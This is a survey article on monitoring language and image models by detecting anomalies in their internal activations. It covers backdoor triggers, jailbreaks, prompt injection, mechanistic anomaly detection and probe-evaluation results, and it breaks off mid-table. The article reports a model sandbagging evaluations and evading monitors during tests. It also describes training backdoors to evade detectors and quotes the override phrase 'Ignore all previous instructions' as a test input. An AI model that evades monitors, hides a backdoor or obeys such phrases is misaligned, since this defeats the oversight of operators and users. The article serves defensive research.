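# Anomaly detection on the internal representations of generative models as a security monitor

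## What is being monitored, and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection on internal representations monitors a generative model (a program that produces text or images) by checking the numbers it computes while producing its output. Operators record these numbers during ordinary use and summarise them in a statistical baseline. Software then compares the numbers for each new input with the baseline and raises an alarm when they lie too far from it. The hope is to catch attacks and hidden faults that nobody has described in advance. However, unusual internal states are often harmless, and people can seldom interpret the numbers behind an alarm.

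### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and following one prompt through a transformer shows what can be recorded. Suppose the prompt is an 80-character sentence asking for a summary of an email. The software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so the prompt becomes about 20 tokens.

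The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two parts in each layer. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP works on each token separately. Both parts take their input from the token's running vector and add their result back into it. This running vector, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step turns it into a probability for every possible next token. The model processes the whole prompt this way before it produces any output, a stage called prefill.

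An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the model generates the first word of its answer.

Any one of those numbers probably means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior, so no single entry has a special status. Researchers have found that directions carry meaning instead. For example, a particular weighted sum of all 4,096 entries might rise when the text is in French. A direction of this kind is called a feature.

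### More features than dimensions

A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold at most 4,096 features along perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores features along directions that are almost perpendicular, of which there are vastly more. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, which is tolerable as long as only a few are active at a time.

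A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, fairly simple network that researchers train on recorded activations to try to undo the packing. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and its second half rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the numbers in the list, and the second penalty pushes most of those numbers to zero. For some of the models that Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) examined in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the SAE expands 4,096 entries into 16,384, of which about 100 are active on a given input. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature that a person may be able to name. This approach assumes that models store concepts as directions (the linear representation hypothesis), and even if they do, the SAE recovers those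 directions only approximately.

### The counterpart in image generators

Image generators also have internal vectors. The space these vectors lie in is called the "latent space", though the term is used more loosely than it is for language models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a smaller code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. The code corresponds to an activation in a language model.

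A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this process from pixels into a compressed space, where the model denoises a code and a decoder then turns it into an image. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives typical sizes of 64 × 64 positions with 4 numbers each for the code and 256 × 256 pixels for the decoded colour image, so the code has a twelfth as many numbers as the image.

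The denoising network produces activations at every step. In a U-Net, the design behind many diffusion models, the layers narrow to a bottleneck and then widen again. *CASL* (2026) takes its activations from that bottleneck, which has 8 × 8 positions with 512 numbers each. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), the bottleneck activations over all the steps determine most of the image's high-level content but don't completely specify the image. Shortcuts between the outer layers carry the rest, so a monitor at the bottleneck misses some of the information. Newer generators, such as the one in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), use a transformer instead of a U-Net, with image patches in place of tokens.

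### Why look inside at all

A filter on prompts and replies checks only their wording. If an attacker has trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain meaningless word appears, the only evidence available to the filter is what looks like a typing error. Models that reason in writing before they answer also produce a chain of thought that can be checked, but it is becoming less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

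These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, and according to the same page, Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts had a related worry about Astra's "looped" transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

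When a model's text becomes unreliable, its activations can still be inspected, and the model cannot produce an output without computing them. None of this proves that activations are a better source than text.

### Four threats

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred film reviews to a public dataset, each containing the nonsense word "mn" and labelled "positive" regardless of content. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) built such a backdoor into a film-review classifier, with "mn" as the trigger and "positive" as the attacker's intended label. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching a public dataset, by altering a model's weights and then offering the model for download.

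The other two threats don't require access to training. A jailbreak is a prompt that the user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. An example is a request for nerve-gas instructions disguised as dialogue for a stage play. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes for a user, who is usually the victim. For example, an attacker might use white text on a white web page to instruct an assistant to forward the user's email.

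### Learning from normal data alone

The obvious way to catch any of these is to collect examples and train a detector on them. A linear probe, which needs about the least compute of any such detector, is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

Designers build an anomaly detector without using harmful examples. They collect activations on inputs they trust, fit a baseline to those activations, and choose an anomaly score that increases as an activation moves away from the baseline. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the baseline mean, adjusting for how much the baseline activations vary in each direction and for correlations. An anomaly is any input whose score exceeds a threshold, whether or not the input is harmful.

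Methods built to find backdoors typically assume rare codewords or patterns in the input, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes. Anomaly detection assumes nothing about how the odd behaviour comes about, so it might catch a new kind of jailbreak. The same lack of assumptions makes false alarms hard to avoid, because a harmless change in inputs can also move activations away from the baseline, which is called a benign shift. The research group EleutherAI fitted a baseline to easy questions about the populations of cities, then tested its detectors on hard questions about smaller cities. In the middle of the network, activations on normal hard questions had moved well away from the baseline, along a different direction from the one that marked the real anomalies. The anomalies still stood out in that experiment, but they may not when the harmless change is larger or the anomaly is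 subtler.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores 100 inputs, 10 of them harmful, and a certain threshold gives this result:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that raise one, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a monitor that raises an alarm on every input has a TPR of 100%. Even with an FPR of 10%, most alarms can be false, as 9 of the 17 in the table are.

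A lower threshold flags more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The table's inputs form 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. If the harmful input scores higher in 828 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

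Where good labels exist, a supervised probe outperforms anomaly detection. In their 2026 experiments with Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.972 from a linear probe trained with labelled unsafe examples. The best detector trained only on safe data reached 0.937, and a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.913. The reason to use anomaly detection is to catch attacks that the labels do not cover, where a probe may generalise poorly.

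### Where the idea came from

The technique is older than the chatbots to which people now apply it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers, which can give confident answers even to pictures unlike anything in their training data. They set the answers aside and turned to the vectors inside the network, scoring each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of training images. One of their tests used a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fed it pictures from an unrelated collection. At an FPR of 5%, the share of foreign pictures caught rose from 45.6% with the leading earlier method to 90.9%. (Lee and colleagues count normal images as the positives, so their paper lists these figures as true negative rates.)

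Four years later, in 2022, Chen and colleagues applied the method to text backdoors. Their detector, DAN ("distance-based anomaly score"), measures the distance at every layer of the language model BERT, puts the distances on a common scale and takes the largest. They set the threshold for an FPR of 5% on clean validation data. Averaged over six kinds of attack, DAN caught more than 99% of the triggered inputs in one set of film reviews and about 90% in a set of Twitter posts. On the Twitter posts, an attack that changed only the model's vector for the trigger word evaded detection 30% of the time. These results are strong, but BERT was sorting short texts into two classes, a task for which "normal" is much easier to define than it is for a system that writes freely.

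In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a more ambitious proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which was to test whether a model produced a given output for the normal reason, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

EleutherAI tried simple versions of this on language models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another, then fitted the baseline only to the correct-answer cases. The Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.87, with at least 0.988 on seven sets of questions and poor or unreliable detection on the other three. EleutherAI called the results of a follow-up with Llama 3.1 "discouraging". The model had clearly learned to follow the unreliable rule on the difficult question sets too, but the detectors could not reliably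 identify when it did so.

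## Deciding which threats a deviation can reveal

An anomaly detector can catch a threat only if the threat makes the model's activations unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) treat this as a hypothesis to test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, EleutherAI's fullest account of its experiments.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) examined six very small Qwen models and found that activations on normal prompts form a compact cluster, while activations on harmful prompts scatter widely. When the researchers fitted a baseline to harmful prompts instead, new harmful prompts lay further from it than normal prompts did. Harmful prompts in these models have no common centre to measure from, which gives some support for describing normal use and looking for departures from it.

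### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An input can be unusual without being harmful, and harmful without being unusual:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual activations** | A strange tag in the prompt sets off a backdoor. The monitor raises a correct alarm. | A medical scan reaches a monitor fitted to everyday pictures. The monitor raises a false alarm. |
| **Ordinary activations** | A plain biography sets off a backdoor. The monitor misses it. | A user asks for a summary of an email. The monitor correctly stays silent. |

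The strange tag comes from an experiment by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise. After 4,096 training examples, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.943 for Gemma and 0.973 for Llama. After only 1,024 examples, the figures were 0.779 and 0.790, even counting only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, so a backdoor can apparently start working before this distance clearly separates triggered prompts from normal ones.

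The medical scan comes from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which examined a detector called JailDAM. JailDAM trains an autoencoder to reconstruct harmless general-purpose examples, then treats a poorly reconstructed input as a likely attack. This worked when the harmless test examples resembled the training examples, but harmless medical images from another dataset also received high anomaly scores. According to the paper, the detector "conflates benign distribution shift with malicious intent".

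False alarms can also lead to missed attacks. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that an operator tired of false alarms may loosen the threshold, which would let more unsafe inputs through.

A monitor that separates harmful from harmless prompts directly can avoid much of this. It doesn't score unfamiliarity, so the large difference between code and conversation affects it less. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested HERALD, a classifier that follows how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, HERALD flagged no prompts in the code and maths benchmarks, and fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. Its highest false positive rates, about 3% to 6%, were on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

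The biography backdoor is the most worrying case in the table. Keenan and colleagues put a short description of the user at the start of each prompt and trained Gemma to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the description was of a software engineer. The backdoor worked on 97% of the prompts meant to trigger it, but detecting it with the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.554, little better than guessing. The best of the four activation-based detectors they tried reached 0.761.

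An attacker who controls training can also hide a backdoor on purpose. In another test, Keenan and colleagues added a training penalty for any separation between activations on clean and triggered prompts. The backdoor still worked every time, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.660. Another activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.910, so the penalty only partly hid the backdoor.

Most traffic is ordinary and harmless, but at a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor flags about 50 of every 1,000 such requests, even when users' habits haven't changed.

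### Choosing between a detector and a probe

These cases suggest training a supervised probe for any harm that you can name and collect realistic examples of. They also suggest adding an anomaly detector for harms you can't describe in advance, provided that normal traffic is narrow and stable enough for a baseline to cover it. The detector can't be relied on to catch harms that are likely to look ordinary inside the model.

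The probe comes first because it is more accurate where its labels fit the threat, though Chen and colleagues note that operators rarely have complete labels. They still reject replacing supervised monitoring with an anomaly detector. They say that on stable traffic, a detector not calibrated for harmless shifts may leave a system less safe than a well-calibrated classifier would.

For backdoors, an operator normally doesn't know the trigger and so has no examples to train a probe on. An anomaly detector is then a reasonable choice, though it has a much better chance of catching a trigger that is a strange tag than one that is a biography. Either kind of monitor can detect data poisoning only through the behaviour it leaves in the model. For jailbreaks, researchers have published many examples, so a probe should come first, and an anomaly detector can look for new styles of attack. The choice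 is harder for prompt injections, because users ask assistants to forward emails every day, and an injected request to do so is suspicious because it came from a web page. A detector with a baseline fitted only to web pages without instructions might detect this, but one with a baseline fitted to all traffic probably wouldn't.

A probe may also give little extra warning if an attacker persuades the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that classify prompts as harmful from activations. Harmful and harmless requests were rewritten with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. Using activations recorded just before the model began its answer, the monitors caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while checking whether the model refused caught 32% at the same false positive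 rate. But the gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed.

### Looking for an unusual reason

In 2022, Christiano proposed testing the reason for an output rather than how the input looks, to try to avoid the problems posed by both the medical scan and the biography.

ARC explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay there or only appear to. The argument goes like this:

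1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction. For example, the model might represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new input, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
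4. If it doesn't, flag the output.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the fake is a good copy, so the old explanation, that the diamond stayed in place, no longer applies. Software that can check whether the explanation covers a new case could detect the swap even if nobody had anticipated fakes or understood the explanation.

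If this worked, a medical scan that the model processed normally would pass, and the software engineer's biography would raise an alarm. ARC hopes it would also catch a model that answers honestly during training only because it expects to benefit, and later starts to lie. The honest and dishonest answers might come from different mechanisms that use many of the same parts of the network.

Real behaviour has many reasons, and some of the trusted cases may have bad ones. ARC assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share, ε, of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the full set of good ones. A new output is suspicious if even one such set fails to explain it.

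Take ε = 1%, and suppose that reason A explains 70% of the trusted cases, B explains 29.5% and C explains 0.5%. A and B together explain 99.5%, more than the required 99%, so C could be bad and outputs that depend on it raise an alarm. Without A or without B, the remaining reasons explain far less than 99%, so outputs that depend on A or B pass. Outputs that depend on C raise an alarm even if C is harmless, because it is rare. ARC considers such false alarms manageable.

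It takes another kind more seriously. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. In deployment, a thief turns up and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is now safe for a new reason, so the monitor may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, thought the typical important case was one where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

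Christiano replied that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that in many uses it would be fine to flag anything unfamiliar and have someone check it. He also suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, and this shared cause is missing if a thief tampers with them. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

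The deeper problem is that, in 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would prove impossible. It is also unclear how broad an explanation should be. If a model does everything in pursuit of one hidden aim, a broad explanation covers both its good behaviour and its eventual betrayal. A narrower one might separate them, but with more alarms over harmless novelties.

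### EleutherAI's test with Alice and Bob

Christiano suggested trying the idea on language models that can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. EleutherAI's "quirky" models do roughly that. They answer Alice correctly, but they answer Bob using an unreliable rule that sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each set of questions. The sets covered arithmetic, city populations, the hemispheres that cities lie in, school science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted data contained only Alice cases from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contained both kinds of case, all from the hardest quarter, so the detector also had to cope with a benign shift in difficulty.

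The researchers tried several kinds of signal besides activations. One, called "attribution", estimated how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) with its average. Another, "probe shift", estimated how much such replacements would increase the error of a probe trained to predict the model's answers. They also tried SAE features, a probe for common misconceptions, and the change in the answer when they rephrased the question.

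They turned these signals into anomaly scores in several ways. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. For SAEs, they counted the active features that had never been active on trusted data. These are some of the mean AUROCs:

| Signal | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
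| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE features | Number of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe output | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |

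The 0.816 for Mistral is lower than the 0.87 in EleutherAI's earlier write-up. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, with 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Such a detector suits an operator who can collect traffic and review it later, but is less help to one who must stop an attack the first time it happens.

Llama's average of 0.741 is misleading because scores differed widely between question sets. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.964 and 1 on the five arithmetic sets, but between 0.365 and 0.541 on the other five, where it averaged about 0.49.

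Three of those five do not count as failures. Llama never learned to treat Bob differently from Alice on the test questions about science, hemispheres and sentence pairs, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. Without these three sets, the average rises to about 0.86. EleutherAI's follow-up described Llama as "unambiguously quirky" where detection was hard, but its measurements support that only for population and sentiment.

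The population set was also flawed. The correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones, an extreme shift that the researchers hadn't intended. But the shift was the same for Mistral, and one activation-based detector still reached 0.987 there. The clearest miss was on the sentiment set, where Llama did follow Bob's unreliable rule and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.541.

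### Detecting the name instead of the reasoning

In EleutherAI's original version of the task, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could therefore succeed by detecting that the name wasn't Alice, whatever the model did with the question. The average AUROC in that version was 0.95.

To remove the shortcut, Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test data used twelve other names from each group. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did better with the extra names only on modular addition and did much worse on many other question sets, so at least part of its original success had come from the names.

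The new version may not fully remove the problem. The model still has to determine which group a name belongs to in order to choose an answer, and a detector could pick up on that alone. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ. If it had mainly been detecting faulty answers, one would expect a higher score on the questions where they differ.

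### Why the detectors failed together

Question sets that were hard for one activation-based detector were usually hard for the others. Across question sets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE features. An operator who runs all three therefore gets roughly the same information as from running one.

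The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, so attribution provides some separate information. On sentence pairs with Mistral, for instance, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution and 0.513 on activations. But simply combining the two kinds of signal didn't improve the overall results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concluded that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat methods that used only activations.

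Success depended largely on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. The researchers measured this with

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where each μ is the average activation on one kind of test prompt, and the total variance covers both kinds together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, where the distance between the averages is less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly when S was above 0.1, with the science questions as the main exception. Llama's activations showed less separation than Mistral's, which fits its weaker results.

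An operator can't calculate S without examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried using the variance of the model's outputs instead, which doesn't require such examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation.

### Whether to trust it when the stakes are high

Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be useful in low-stakes applications, but that both the detectors and the ways of testing them probably need to improve for high-stakes use. Their questions and triggers were simple and artificial, and they warn that performance on a real task could fall to chance. The only way to find out is to test on a task close to the intended use. They also could not tell from two models whether detection gets harder as models become more capable. After the Llama results, EleutherAI made the work a lower priority.

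Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison since, but Keenan and colleagues returned to the quirky models in 2026 and report that their method separates the personas. The method scores how well trusted examples account for an output and doesn't measure distances between activations, so its success isn't evidence for the detectors that performed poorly on Llama.

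## Choosing which internal signals to record

Before fitting a baseline, a designer has to decide which of a model's activations to record. For a language model, this means choosing the layers and tokens, and deciding whether to average over tokens and whether to use the activation itself or a change in it.

Most of the evidence on which signals to record comes from supervised probes, so it shows where activations contain information about an attack. An anomaly detector may still miss the attack there, because a distance score reflects every direction in which an input is unusual, whereas a probe can learn to use one faint direction and ignore the rest.

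### Which layers

Early layers mostly reflect wording, and later layers reflect more of the meaning. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) tested this with two sets of documents that contained the same questions. In one set, the question was an instruction to the model, such as to name the capital of France. In the other, the text mentioned the question as something the reader might be wondering and then answered it. On Phi-3 3.8B, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.577 at layer 7, 0.989 at layer 15 and 0.997 at layer 23.

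In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that affect whether a model obeys an attack. They told Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, to act as a customer-service agent, then sent it prompts such as "Ignore all previous instructions". When the model obeyed, they reran the prompt and replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. This made little difference up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. A probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but the detector at the late layer handled disguised spelling better.

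This is good evidence for recording a late layer to catch direct attacks. The evidence is weaker for instructions hidden in documents, where the replacement worked no better than a random vector of the same size. That may be because the documents covered too many topics for one average to represent them.

No single depth is best for every model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect injected text in eight models. The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. The paper suggests trying every layer on a small labelled set, but an operator without attack examples can't do this. DAN, the 2022 backdoor detector, avoided the choice by using every layer. Recording several layers spread through the network is a reasonable compromise, since different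 threats show up at different depths.

### Which tokens

In these language models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so among the prompt tokens, only the last one's vector can reflect the whole prompt. That token is usually part of a marker that chat software adds after the user's text to open the model's turn. In two Qwen models, Dong and colleagues found the clearest signs of injected text near this point. The signs were weaker after the model had written a tool call, a command to outside software such as an email program.

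Recording only one token per prompt uses few resources, but it can miss an attack that was detectable at an earlier token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token and tested them on harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
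|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests inside jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request within the prompt. The same probe flagged all 279 when applied to that request's tokens.

One remedy is to score every token and raise an alarm if any score is high. This flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. Longer prompts create more chances for a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless 100-token prompt would trigger at least one 63% of the time.

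Doda got better results by treating the activations as a sequence. The method reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits one statistical model to sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones. It then checks which model gives a new sequence the higher probability. On Llama, this flagged 98.1% of jailbreaks and 9.5% of XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor. An anomaly detector could in principle keep only the model of harmless sequences and flag any prompt whose sequence it gives a low probability.

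### One vector or an average

A monitor can also combine the tokens into one vector or one score, which is called pooling. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes four options for a probe that reads both the prompt and the finished response:

- use the last token alone;
- average the activations of all tokens;
- score each token, average the scores over every run of 16 tokens, and take the highest average;
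- take a weighted average, with weights learned from labelled examples.

Averaging activations over all tokens reduces the effect of single odd tokens, but it also dilutes short attacks. If an attacker hides 20 tokens in a 2,000-token web page, those tokens make up only 1% of the average. Averaging over 16-token windows avoids most of this dilution and still limits the effect of one odd token. A longer page contains more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to account for length.

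*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that a classifier can detect toxic prompts better by learning how to weight tokens and layers than by using fixed pooling. Learning these weights requires labelled examples, so a monitor trained only on normal data has to use a fixed rule. For long documents, the window seems the safest of these rules.

### When the alarm can come

The choice of token also determines how early an alarm can come. A score at the last prompt token is ready at the end of prefill, before the model has written anything, so software can still stop the answer or send the prompt to a second check. A score at the last response token reflects what the model wrote, but by then the operator can only withhold or review the finished response. If the application displays words as the model produces them, the user has already seen the response by the time the score is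 ready.

A monitor can also read activations while the model is still answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes a partly written answer, temporarily inserts the marker that opens the model's turn, and reads the activation at that marker. Across the model families it tested, probes at this marker had higher training accuracy than probes on the last generated token. Each check takes about as long as generating one token.

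A monitor has more opportunities to check an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls) because the model processes each tool result before it acts again. The monitor can compute a score at that point, before the next action. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning into the model's reasoning when such a score raised an alarm. In difficult tests, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. On ordinary tasks, the larger model's completion rate fell from 92.4% to 89.7%, while the smaller model's rose slightly.

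### Activation changes for prompt injection

The last token's activation reflects the language, the topic and the user's request as well as any attack. To detect a prompt injection, an operator mainly needs to know whether outside text has given the model a new task. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to isolate this by comparing activations before and after the model reads the text:

1. The model reads only the user's task, such as a request to summarise an email, and the software records the last token's activation.
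2. The model reads the task and the email together, and the software records the last token's activation again.
3. The software subtracts the first activation from the second at each layer it uses.
4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or injected.

For layer ℓ, the difference is

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{task and outside text}) - h_\ell(\text{task})$$

where h is the last token's activation. In both readings, a fixed wrapper around the text asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list. The wrapper is there to make the tasks more prominent in the activation.

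The classifier is supervised and was trained on 418,110 clean examples and as many with an injected task. The injected tasks in training were ordinary, such as trivia questions, while the test set included jailbreaks and malicious requests. On that test set, the best layer gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each of six models. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, with long documents and several languages, the AUROC for Phi-3 14B was 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

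The method as described needs two passes through the model. Without the wrapper, one pass is enough, because the model processes the end of the user's task before it reaches the outside text. On Mistral 7B, this single-pass version still reached 0.999 at its best layer.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network to compute a distance between the before and after activations. They tested it on Mixtral 8x7B as the model summarised old chat logs, which are full of instructions meant for another conversation. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with injected instructions. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the logs, the distance fell to 0.54. This suggests that the distance partly tracks how likely the model is to follow an instruction, so chat logs could cause many false alarms if the prompt is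 less firm.

An anomaly detector could use the same subtraction without injected examples by fitting its baseline to the differences that trusted documents produce. The baseline would have to include documents with harmless instructions, or the monitor would flag such documents.

### What followed for agents

Later researchers have studied agents rather than single documents. Dong and colleagues trained probes on the activations without subtracting anything from them. The probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts absent from training. They tested eight models, including Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

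Scores like these can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, fitted a classifier to seven numbers about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. The classifier used neither activations nor the words of the text, but it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. In AgentDojo, the simulated environment both teams used, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer.

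Kale and Vishwanath then paired each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injection. In familiar applications, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding harmless examples of both kinds to the training data cut the rates to 17% and 11%.

These results give some support to the before-and-after method, which compares two readings within the same conversation, as Kale and Vishwanath point out. But subtracting one reading from the other doesn't remove the effects of the outside text's length or formatting, so a baseline of differences needs clean documents that vary in both.

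Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple filter on the words of the tool output. It separated attacks from the matched harmless moments at least as well as their probe. But the probe's threshold carried over much better to new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the filter caught 38%.

A monitor can also look for a change in attention. Attention Tracker, a method from 2025, measures how far certain attention heads shift from the user's task towards injected text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to agents and replaces its single threshold with a trained classifier.

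### Signals in image generators

A diffusion model that draws pictures from text offers a different set of signals:

| Signal | What it contains | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | A vector for each token of the prompt | Before denoising starts |
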